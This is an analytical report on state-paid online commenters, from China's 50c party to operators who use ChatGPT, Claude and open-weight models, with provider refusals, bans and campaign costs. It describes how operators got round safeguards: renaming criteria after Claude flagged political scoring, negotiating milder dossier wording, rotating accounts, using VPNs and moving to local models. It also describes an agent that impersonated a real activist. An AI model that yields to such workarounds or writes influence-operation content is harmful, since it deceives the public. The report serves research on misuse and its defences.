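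There is good reason to suspect that Zhanggong's rate was unusually high. The district belonged to the Jiangxi Soviet, which Mao Zedong and other Communist leaders established in 1931, and is proud of its revolutionary history. Of its 30,215 posts in 2013, the year used for the estimate, more than 18,000 (about 60 per cent) praised veterans and martyrs around Qingming, the April festival when Chinese families honour their dead. A district with fewer martyrs to praise might have posted far less. If the rest of China had posted nothing for the festival, the published method would give an estimate of about 180 million posts.

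But the count could also be too low. King and colleagues came across anecdotal evidence that the police and the Communist Youth League may run their own commenters, whose posts would not necessarily pass through a district propaganda office.

A cruder calculation gives some support to the scaling. Multiplying Zhanggong's 154,216 posts by China's 2,862 county-level units gives about 441 million posts, without using the number of people online. This still assumes that Zhanggong was typical.

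### Asking suspected commenters

The two rules for finding exclusive accounts could easily misidentify an ordinary citizen who comments on a local government page and has few followers. To test the rules, King and colleagues had team members pose as ordinary citizens and send private messages to a random sample of suspected commenters across China. They complimented each person on an inspiring comment and asked, in the government's own neutral terms, whether the person had any experience of online commenting or guiding public opinion.

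King and colleagues put the same question to known commenters from the leaked emails and to a third group of random Weibo users who had more than ten followers and didn't engage with government accounts. Of those who answered, 59 per cent of the suspects said yes, compared with 57 per cent of the known commenters and 19 per cent of the third group. The researchers concluded that the suspects were all commenters and that the other 41 per cent had lied.

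This check makes it hard to believe that most of the suspected commenters were ordinary citizens, but it is weaker evidence that none of them were. Only 6.5 per cent of those contacted replied, and King and colleagues kept the sample size secret to protect people. The third group also leaves out the citizens most likely to be mistaken for commenters, those who follow government pages and have few followers. Some of these citizens might truthfully say they had experience of "online commenting". If half of the 829 Zhanggong accounts found outside the emails belonged to such people, the national estimate would fall to about 268 million.

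### Cheering at sensitive moments

King and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of the posts in the emails were cheerleading, which covers patriotism, slogans and gratitude to past heroes. One post reads, in full, "I love China". Another 14 per cent offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions, such as thanks for a housing policy, and almost none of the posts argued with anybody.

Workers might have reported their cheerful posts to the office and left out their arguments. To check, King and colleagues downloaded all the posts they could, 167,977 in total, from the 498 active Weibo accounts named in the emails. After they excluded personal and commercial posts, the share of cheerleading fell to 51 per cent, but argument still made up only 6 per cent. In a random sample of 100 other counties, 64 per cent of posts from suspected accounts were cheerleading and about 8 per cent were argument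 or taunting of foreign countries.

The posts came in bursts. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong authorities sent an email at 5.30 pm highlighting three popular posts about Xinjiang and calling the riots a terrorist incident. By 8 pm they had told the city government that they had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". Another burst, of 3,500 posts, followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi in 2014. Its subjects included good governance and people's livelihoods.

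Instructions from Xi also seem to have increased the commenters' activity. In February 2014 he told officials to get better at guiding opinion online. Zhanggong's commenters created 156 social media accounts that month, up from an average of 7.7 a month.

King and colleagues infer that the purpose was distraction, because changing the subject can end a quarrel that arguing with critics would prolong. Harvard Magazine's *China's Social-Media Smoke Screen* reports that King compared the tactic to interrupting a family row by suggesting ice cream. The Shanshan episode supports the inference most strongly, because the office moved from the riots to unrelated good news within hours.

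Other bursts are harder to interpret. Any propaganda office would post cheerful comments on Martyrs' Day, during a party congress or on the anniversary of a regional subsidy, whether or not it wanted to distract anyone. King and colleagues reply that officials fear protests during holidays and political meetings, and that Qingming especially has a history of protests. That may be true, but it would allow almost any burst to count as distraction. They also acknowledge they couldn't measure whether the posts distracted anybody.

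A later leak from another city supports their interpretation. ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor*, a joint investigation with The New York Times, drew on more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 other files from the internet regulator's offices in Hangzhou. In February 2020 Li Wenliang, a doctor whom police had threatened for warning about the coronavirus, died of COVID-19. Amid public grief and anger, officials used fake commenters to flood social media with distracting chatter. Officials told them to hide their identities and avoid "crude patriotism and sarcastic praise", instructions that much of the Zhanggong archive would not have met.

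### Objections from the state press and from other researchers

The closest thing to an official Chinese response was an editorial published on 21 May 2016 in the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily. It responded to an early draft of the article, which put the total at 488 million posts, as ChinaFile's *The Chinese Trolls Who Pump Out 488 Million Fake Social Media Posts* reported. The published article changed the total to 448 million, but some press accounts still use the old number.

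King and colleagues translated the editorial line by line. It called the researchers arrogant and naive, and accused them of confusing official information, state media and ordinary people's comments with one another. It also complained that they relied on individual cases the newspaper couldn't verify. It said "public opinion guidance" was legitimate and generally accepted in China.

King and colleagues answered that they had counted only posts made at the government's direction, and added a footnote distinguishing these from posts by volunteers and commercial posters. They also tested the claim about public acceptance of opinion guidance. Among comments on the newspaper's own site that expressed a view, 82 per cent supported it. On Weibo, only 30 per cent did, and 63 per cent were critical.

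They went further and treated the editorial as tacit confirmation of their results because, they said, it summarised the findings without disputing them. This reading seems too generous, since the newspaper called the evidence unverifiable and said it gave a false picture of the Chinese internet. DW, the German broadcaster, observed that the newspaper neither explicitly acknowledged nor denied that the 50c party existed.

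Research that finds commenters taking sides on controversial subjects is a more serious challenge. In *Manufacturing Consent in Cyberspace* (2015), Han examined 396 comments under a news report on the 2013 trial of Bo Xilai, a fallen member of the party's Politburo. None directly questioned the trial, even though the site was known for its critical users. Two accounts, one registered in the far south and one in the far north-east, posted the same sentence praising the trial's fairness. Han also quotes a report in which the Shanghai Communist Youth League boasted that the city's commenters had "engaged in" a series of online incidents in 2009, including those over a building collapse and the self-immolation of a resident resisting demolition.

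King and colleagues object that Han had no verified list of commenters and had to rely on anecdote and intuition, such as whether a comment seemed like propaganda. This is a fair criticism of the Bo Xilai example, but it doesn't apply to the Shanghai report, which came from the organisation that did the commenting. However, the report doesn't show whether the commenters argued or changed the subject.

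Some of the arguing probably comes from volunteers. *A Different Kind of Army*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes volunteer commentators who are expected to wage "targeted public opinion struggles" against unwelcome content. A review of Han's later book in Pacific Affairs describes unpaid nationalists who patrol the internet to defend the state. But the book also finds that state-sponsored commenters denigrate dissenters, according to China Research Center's *Contesting Cyberspace in China*. The distraction finding is therefore well supported for district propaganda offices in 2013 and 2014, but less so for every other body that employs commenters.

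The finding that Zhanggong's commenters got no extra pay also doesn't apply everywhere in China. Han reports that the city of Changsha began hiring commenters in 2004 for 600 yuan a month plus 50 cents a post. A party website in Hengyang capped such payments at 100 yuan a month. ProPublica found a document listing rates in Guangzhou of $25 for an original post of more than 400 characters and one cent for a repost.

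### Counts from other cases

Miller (2016), in *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata*, analysed 70 million comments on 19 Chinese news sites and attributed about 15 per cent of them to government commenters. This share is far larger than 1 in 377, which is plausible if officials concentrate on news stories. However, if the method wrongly flagged 6 per cent of genuine comments, those errors could account for about a third of the comments attributed to the government.

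In Azerbaijan, Facebook removed 589 profiles, 7,665 Pages and 437 Instagram accounts that it linked to the ruling party or its youth branch, according to The Battleground's *Facebook Makes You Stronger* (2021). Pages are meant for businesses and public figures, but people in this network used them only to comment, in regular weekday shifts, according to a Facebook statement quoted by Public Radio of Armenia. The commenting continued after the removals. A Guardian analysis found that 294 of the top 301 comments on a later post by an independent Azerbaijani outlet came from Pages, according to the Armenian news site 1lurer.am (2021).

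| Case | Count | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhanggong, 2013–14 | 43,757 | Posts | Leaked emails, King and colleagues |
| China, 2013 | 448 million a year | Posts | Extrapolation, King and colleagues |
| Chinese news sites | About 10.5 million | Comments | Automated classification, Miller |
| Hengyang, 2008 | 1,115 | Replies in one discussion | Official orders and the thread itself, Han |
| Gansu province, 2010 | 650 | Staff, planned | Press report cited by Han |
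| One Hangzhou district, 2020 | 1,500 | Staff who monitored chat groups | Leaked report, ProPublica |
| South Korea, 2012 | 1,008, plus 921 suspected | Twitter accounts | Court records and detection, Keller and colleagues |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 8,691 | Accounts and Pages | Platform takedown, The Battleground |
| Malaysia, 2022 | 848 | Accounts and Pages | Platform takedown, Nimmo and colleagues |

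These numbers can't be added together, even within one country. The 448 million includes Zhanggong's posts and may include many of the comments that Miller classified. Some figures cover a year and others a single discussion. Takedown totals count the accounts a platform found and don't cover what those accounts wrote.

There is no standard rate for converting between numbers of people, accounts and posts. One commercial campaign in China used more than 800 paid posters and nearly 20,000 user IDs, or about 25 IDs each, according to *Battling the Internet Water Army* (2011). In Zhanggong, many employees posted from a personal account under their own name. Output per account also varies widely. In South Korea, fewer than 2,000 accounts produced hundreds of thousands of tweets, while the 689 posts from exclusive Weibo accounts in the Zhanggong emails average between three and four per account.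 *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*, from the German social science institute GESIS, reviewed about 20,000 accounts from several campaigns and found that between 0 and 18 per cent of them, depending on the campaign, regularly posted more than 50 tweets a day.

Staff numbers are the easiest to misread because they don't show how much each person wrote. Journalists have put the 50c party at between 500,000 and two million people. If two million people wrote 448 million posts a year, each would have written fewer than five a week, which a civil servant could do during a short break. At the rate Cyber Front Z demanded, 200 comments every working day, about 9,000 full-time workers could have written the same number.

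## How state-linked operators already use language models

Language models can now write the comments that governments have paid people to write, and state-linked operators have used them for this since at least 2024. In most known cases, people still choose the subject and run the accounts, while the model drafts, translates or does office paperwork. A few operators have let software run the accounts.

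Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both can examine what users asked for, and both publish reports on accounts they have banned. They rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform, Category Four that mainstream media picked it up, and Category Six that it led to a policy response or a call for violence. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale, co-wrote Meta's 2022 report on the Malaysian network and later moved to OpenAI.

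### Drafting comments for people to post

In the simplest arrangement, an operator asks a chatbot for a batch of comments and people post them from fake accounts. STOIC, an Israeli company, worked roughly this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* covers five operations, including STOIC's, that OpenAI said it had disrupted by May 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that STOIC used OpenAI's models to write and edit comments and articles for Instagram, Facebook and X and to invent biographies for its fake accounts. Nimmo said that all five operations mixed machine-written text with human writing, and that AI had not solved their main problem of getting the text in front of people.

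The New York Times reported that the Israeli government had organised and paid for the campaign. According to Mia Sato in The Verge, the newspaper found that the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had set aside about $2 million for it, and that hundreds of accounts posing as Americans had targeted members of Congress with pro-Israel messages. The ministry denied any connection with STOIC. The campaign achieved little, since none of the five operations rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

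The Philippine operation that OpenAI named "High Five" resembled the work of the contractors Ong and Cabañes described in 2018. In June 2025 OpenAI traced it to Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company. The company's staff used ChatGPT to suggest themes for replies to political posts, then to write large numbers of very short comments in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. The comments, posted on TikTok and Facebook, praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr and attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte. OpenAI saw little engagement from outside the network. It did not identify the client, which could have been a party, a wealthy supporter or a public office.

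Operators in Iran have repeatedly used the same method. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes users who prompted in Persian for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted them on X. OpenAI reported another Iranian operation in October 2026, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers the operation's "mass commenting". These comments were in English and Persian, and investigators found few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI did not identify the people or organisations responsible. The same operators had much more success writing as seven invented journalists, under whose names they placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers.

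Tweets generated with the same prompt can reach audiences of very different sizes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Fish Food", an operation whose users wrote material for Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

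OpenAI concluded that an account's following probably mattered more than whether a machine had written the text. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but it's hard to dispute that the following mattered. None of the tweets was written by a person, though, so they can't show whether human-written ones would have done better or worse. OpenAI also couldn't tell how the text got from the chatbot to the accounts. Rybar may have run the accounts itself, paid their owners or simply given the text to sympathisers.

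OpenAI did not name a government client for Fish Food, so any claim that a state paid for it is an inference. But one user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign probably run by a social media team at a private technology company that worked for Chinese provincial governments. The team wrote its prompts in Chinese and asked for English comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted these on X with links to genuine news stories. The team also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had meaningful reach beyond its own accounts.

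This is the same contracting arrangement that governments used before language models, except that the staff no longer need good English. A user in a second Chinese cluster called its accounts a "water army", the old name for hired posters. The group requested comments in bulk, with short character limits and a colloquial tone. Its prompts used many terms from China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, employed the users. OpenAI rated this campaign Category One.

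Operators still set quotas. OpenAI found an operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its instructions to a hired operator in Pakistan required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. No government is known to have been behind the operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public comment. Many of them praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator also used the same template to promote shops, and Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved.

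### Reports, plans and staff appraisals

Some operators have also used language models for the paperwork that quotas create. One user associated with Chinese law enforcement repeatedly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics. In one report the user claimed that 300 operators were at work in a single province, and in others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user referred to more than 100 tactics, ranging from flooding critical discussions with irrelevant posts to harassing dissidents' families.

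The user also recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3 per cent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. People usually have reason to exaggerate their results to superiors, so such a poor figure is fairly believable. If the unit was the provincial team of 300, each operator had made about 170 posts on average, which is less than one day's target at Cyber Front Z. But OpenAI did not publish the period the figure covers, and foreign platforms were only a small part of the job, as the user described millions of posts on Chinese networks.

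OpenAI could check some of these claims against the public record. The user described spreading a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such material was circulating. Other claims, including the staff numbers, come only from the user. The reports have much the same strengths and weaknesses as the Zhanggong emails, but they reached outsiders through a provider's logs.

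Russian operators in Latin America also used ChatGPT mainly to write to an unknown superior. OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They appear to have controlled a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, whose local employees seem to have believed they were doing honest research. Antoniuk reported that the operators did use ChatGPT for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

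OpenAI pointed to connections between the campaign and Politology, but made no formal attribution. Politology is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research Agency. Anthropic linked another operator to Politology. This person worked in the Central African Republic with a radio station that the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company, set up in 2017.

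The radio operator used Claude to manage staff as well as to produce news. Claude drafted contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, wrote job descriptions and scored employees' articles. The operator then asked it which staff to keep or dismiss. When Claude flagged that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. The Internet Research Agency had paid team leaders and reviewers to do similar appraisals. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the operation's material every day.

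Three Iranian accounts show the same use of models for planning. Anthropic traced them to people working within or on behalf of state propaganda institutions, who used Claude to write campaign plans, manuals and lists of targets. Anthropic thinks this would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. People still did much of the later work. One of the operations employed dozens of activists to repackage official bulletins and paid for promotion across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic rated the three operations jointly as Category Three.

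### Accounts run by software

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X belonging to a Russian bot farm. It alleged that a deputy editor-in-chief at the state broadcaster RT had organised the development of the bot farm's software, and that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later led the project with the Kremlin's approval and money. The operators decided what sort of person an account should imitate and what it should promote, and the software then created the profile and posted from it.

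The department called the software AI-enhanced but did not name a model provider or say how many people saw the posts. X suspended the accounts. The allegations about who paid for the operation come from sworn statements that no court has tested at trial. RT answered press questions with a joke about Russians' love of farming.

Automated accounts were in use before language models. Those that tweeted against Malaysia's Bersih rally used templates, so anyone could find their tweets by searching for the opening words. A language model makes this kind of search less effective because it can word the same message differently in every tweet.

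The most detailed recent case of software-run accounts also comes from Malaysia. In 2026 Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build an election manipulation platform. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, slightly more than the network that Meta linked to the Malaysian police. It combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse rewrote genuine Malaysian stories and republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source. The operators also fabricated dossiers on an opposition politician and civil society groups.

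The human operators' role was to choose targets and set engagement levels, such as how many artificial views a politician's posts should get. Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. This doesn't show that he or his office ordered them, since a supporter could have asked for them or a salesman could have been preparing a demonstration. The company also sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one, and no buyer is known.

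The operation's measured reach was modest. The platform's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the numbers, and a firm that sells views has an incentive to report high ones. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it found no sign that real communities had taken up the material.

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. More than 250 commenting accounts on X promoted them, but most of the articles drew little visible response. Anthropic found signs that customers with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo might have been paying for the work, but no evidence that a government directed it.

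### AI agents

An AI agent could in principle do all of these jobs, from choosing a subject to answering replies. The closest documented case is an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Anthropic found that at least four of the people involved worked for the movement's media outlets. The operators told an agent to impersonate a real activist on the messaging service Telegram. It read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know about the impersonation. Standing instructions let the agent keep producing material without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved content and managers reviewed the corrections.

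The closest state-backed equivalent is an operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials. One operator ran it through an AI persona called "Deadshot", which had a file of permanent instructions to campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The operator managed and funded about 300 fake influencer accounts. Claude also wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, worded to avoid mentioning the Emirates. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered it. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three.

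"Deadshot" had a long memory but still depended on the operator to supply topics and run the accounts. Even with AI, the accounts did not look independent of one another. On 4 June 2026, they posted near-identical graphics under a single hashtag.

The New York Times published an investigation of AI agents in September 2026. IntelEye, a private firm, calls its work defensive research, and nobody has shown that a government pays it. Its work is therefore evidence of what the technology can do, but doesn't count as a case of government-paid commenting.

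Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, devotes a section to AI-enabled operations. But there is little sign that governments have handed their networks over to AI agents. Two Six Technologies, a US contractor, tracked Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X and found that their output halved between 2024 and 2026. The number of accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company saw no wide use of agents to create new ones. The company's *More sophistication, less slop* concludes that the operators are probably using AI to improve their posts, not to write more of them.

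This is evidence against the common assumption that making text easier to produce must lead to much more of it. However, the company could count only the accounts it recognised as fake. If models have helped some accounts pass as real, the figures would omit them and output would seem to fall.

| Operation | Payer | Model | What people did | Volume | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC, 2024 | Israeli ministry, according to The New York Times; the ministry denies it | OpenAI's models | Wrote some of the text and ran the accounts | Hundreds of accounts | No higher than Category Two |
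| High Five, 2025 | Client unknown; work done by a marketing firm | ChatGPT | Chose the message and managed the campaign | Large batches of short comments | Little outside engagement |
| Fish Food, 2026 | No government client named | ChatGPT | Wrote the prompts; method of posting unknown | Seven tweets in the measured batch | 57 to over 150,000 views a tweet; Category Three |
| Data centre comments, 2026 | Probably Chinese provincial governments, through a contractor | ChatGPT | Ran American personas | Not published | No meaningful breakout |
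| Cyber special operations, 2025 | Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT for reports; DeepSeek and Qwen, according to the user | 300 operators in one province, according to the user | Over 50,000 posts on Western platforms | Under 150 posts with more than 300 shares or comments |
| Iranian mass commenting, 2026 | Unknown | ChatGPT | Wrote the prompts and pitched articles to editors | Batches of comments; nearly 100 articles | Few likes, views or replies to the comments |
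| Russian bot farm, 2024 | The Kremlin, according to US authorities | Not named | Designed personas and set themes | 968 accounts | Not published |
| Malaysian platform, 2026 | Unknown; sold by a Turkish firm | Claude | Chose targets and set levels | About 1,000 accounts | Category Two |
| Anti-Brotherhood network, 2026 | UAE officials, according to Anthropic | Claude | One operator directed it | About 300 accounts | Category Three |

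The categories measure how far material travelled, not how many people read it. OpenAI put the campaign for the alleged cult leader at the low end of Category Four because Argentinian news sites had published some of its articles, although its typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. It put Fish Food only in Category Three, although one of that operation's tweets was seen over 150,000 times.

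Planted articles seem to reach more people than comments. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that, among the campaigns OpenAI examined that October, those aimed at established media reached more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. One Russian user had 53 articles published online under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", a Norwegian-trained scholar who seems not to exist, while the associated Facebook Pages attracted at most 3,000 followers.

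A network can build a following with few accounts. In August 2026, Meta removed a network of four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that it linked to people in Iran. The accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, and about 79,400 accounts followed them on Instagram, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026).

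### What refusals and bans achieved

A model provider can intervene before anyone posts anything. The best-documented attempt began in mid-October 2025, when the user who wrote the "cyber special operations" reports asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. She was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which called for negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and attempts to stir up anger over US tariffs.

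At the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, clearly on the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Their outline had hardly changed, except that it no longer included Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI's investigators then searched for the hashtags in the report and found them in small numbers on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. None of the YouTube videos they found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had only 108. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts in the first few days. The refusal therefore delayed the operators by perhaps two weeks, while the visible damage to the campaign came from the platforms' account removals.

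The refusal might also have lowered the quality of the operators' work. Their first hashtag was in awkward Japanese, and a more natural version appeared only in November. But nobody has shown which model they used instead, or whether any model wrote the hashtag.

Other refusals blocked one request without stopping the operation. In the Central African Republic, the radio operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead. The refusal probably helped the people concerned, even though the station kept broadcasting. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued building. In June 2026, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher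 Li", for the contractor's team, but it wrote comments on electricity prices for the same users.

Requests for comments are especially hard to refuse because most comments are harmless as text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Requests for a tweet thanking a minister for cheaper electricity, or for the Zhanggong post "I love China", would fall in this zone. The deception lies in who posts the comment and on whose orders, and a user need not tell the model either. A provider that refused every request for fifty cheerful tweets would also refuse many legitimate users, such as shopkeepers.

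Providers have more evidence when they look at an account over time, and they can then ban it. Bans at most inconvenience determined operators. The Iranian users behind STORM-2035 returned after OpenAI banned them in August 2024. In Bangladesh, a man producing fake news in favour of the Awami League, then out of power, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator only after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own service. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks Claude in Iran, but operators in all three countries used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get access.

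Banning a network early may still keep it from building an audience, as Anthropic believes it did with LKM's. But so many similar networks have failed to find an audience on their own that the ban may have made little difference.

### The shift to open-weight models

An operator who tires of refusals and bans can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where no provider can refuse a request, close the account or read the operator's status reports. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic representative Klein said that some actors had moved to open models when the company's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. In the clearest example, Mali's government used Claude to develop a system for monitoring communications and ended up running it locally with other models.

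The user linked to Chinese police claimed to have made a similar move. One of the user's monthly reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and other reports described using locally run models for monitoring, translation and writing. OpenAI could not confirm any of this, but the claim is consistent with the Takaichi campaign, which included AI-generated cartoons apparently not made with OpenAI's models.

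The shift is far from complete. The Chinese contractors whom OpenAI caught in June 2026 were still using ChatGPT through VPNs, although capable Chinese models were freely available to them. OpenAI said it could not know why. They may have preferred ChatGPT's English or not expected to be caught. Some operators use several services at once. The Russian user who published as "Dr Godsin" wrote articles with ChatGPT and seems to have made images with Google's Gemini.

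Provider reports can't show how common private models have become, because each company sees only its own users. An operation that has never used ChatGPT or Claude won't appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's reports, and one that uses ChatGPT only for paperwork will look as if it uses AI only for paperwork. The absence of state-run agents from these reports is therefore weak evidence that no state has them. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they aren't a representative sample.

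The providers also have an interest in what they report. They want to show that their safeguards work, and because they sell language models, they benefit from finding that machine-written propaganda reaches hardly anyone. OpenAI had a direct stake in its June 2026 report, because it builds and depends on data centres and the campaign it exposed opposed them. It also presented the case as part of a contest between "democratic AI" and authoritarian governments. OpenAI acknowledged that public concern about energy prices was genuine, but readers could still easily come to associate opposition to data centres with Beijing, even though the company found that the Chinese comments had hardly any influence.

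Still, the companies have published unflattering details, including the plan that went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help with it and the workarounds that got past Claude. Outsiders have also corroborated some of their findings. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the radio operation in Bangui and independently confirmed who was involved. No one has published similar confirmation of the link between "Deadshot" and Emirati officials, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for it, much as they had to take Meta's about the Malaysian police.

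## What limits a campaign when text is nearly free

A government that replaces its paid commenters with a language model spends less on writing, but it still needs accounts to post from and people to read the posts, and getting them costs almost as much as before.

### The cost of one posted comment

The cost of one posted comment is

w + a/(s·k)

where w is the cost of writing it, a is the price of an account, s is the share of purchased accounts that work, and k is the number of comments a working account posts before the platform removes it. If only one account in ten works, an operator has to buy ten to get one, so a working account costs a/s. Dividing by k spreads that cost over the comments the account posts.

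In a hypothetical campaign, a worker is paid $20 a day to write 100 comments, so each costs $0.20 to write. Accounts cost $0.50 each, but only one in ten works, so a working account costs $5. If each working account posts 20 comments, accounts add $0.25 per comment, for a total of $0.45. If a model wrote the comments for free, each would still cost $0.25.

Free text would cut this operator's costs by 44 per cent. Getting twice as many comments out of each account would cut them by 28 per cent, even while still paying the worker. A language model might also increase the number of comments per account, if its comments look less like spam and the accounts last longer.

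Actual wages have been a little lower than in the example. Cyber Front Z's workers cost about 10 to 15 US cents a comment if they met their targets.

A model costs far less than that. Providers charge by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and each comment uses 1,000 of them, mostly for the instructions and the post it answers, each comment costs one cent. Prices vary widely between models, but even at five cents a comment, a model would cost less than Cyber Front Z's paid commenters.

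An AI agent that has to load pages, read the thread and operate the website could cost much more. If it uses 20,000 tokens per comment at the same price, each comment costs $0.20, the same as one from the worker in the example. An operator could reduce this cost by running a small open-weight model or by using ordinary software to post the comments.

### What accounts cost

Most platforms ask new users for a phone number and text them a code. SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards, sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks the prices for more than 500 platforms. The index's website gives a typical price of around 50 cents, the figure used in the example, but prices differ greatly between countries.

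The table shows the formula's results at these prices, with s still at 0.1 and k at 20. The assumed cost per comment is $0.12 for a paid writer, about the middle of Cyber Front Z's range, and $0.01 for a model. The Malaysian price is from December 2025, and the others are averages for the year to July 2025.

| Where the account is registered | Price of a verification | Account cost per comment | Total with a paid writer | Total with a model | Saving |
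|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $2.47 | $2.59 | $2.48 | 4% |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1.62 | $1.74 | $1.63 | 6% |
| Malaysia | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.32 | $0.21 | 34% |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.13 | $0.25 | $0.14 | 44% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.17 | $0.06 | 65% |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.04 | $0.16 | $0.05 | 69% |

Language models cut a campaign's costs by the largest share where accounts are cheapest. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high account prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules, and they argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation elsewhere.

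An operator can often avoid the expensive countries, though. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about US elections and most users won't know where it was registered. This is harder on WhatsApp and Telegram, where accounts are tied to visible phone numbers. Worldwide, a verification averages $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with about $0.10 for X and Instagram. In the month before national elections, prices also rose by 15 per cent for WhatsApp and 12 per cent for Telegram, which the researchers think reflects demand from influence operations.

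The share of accounts that work also varies widely. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used physical SIM cards or virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block.

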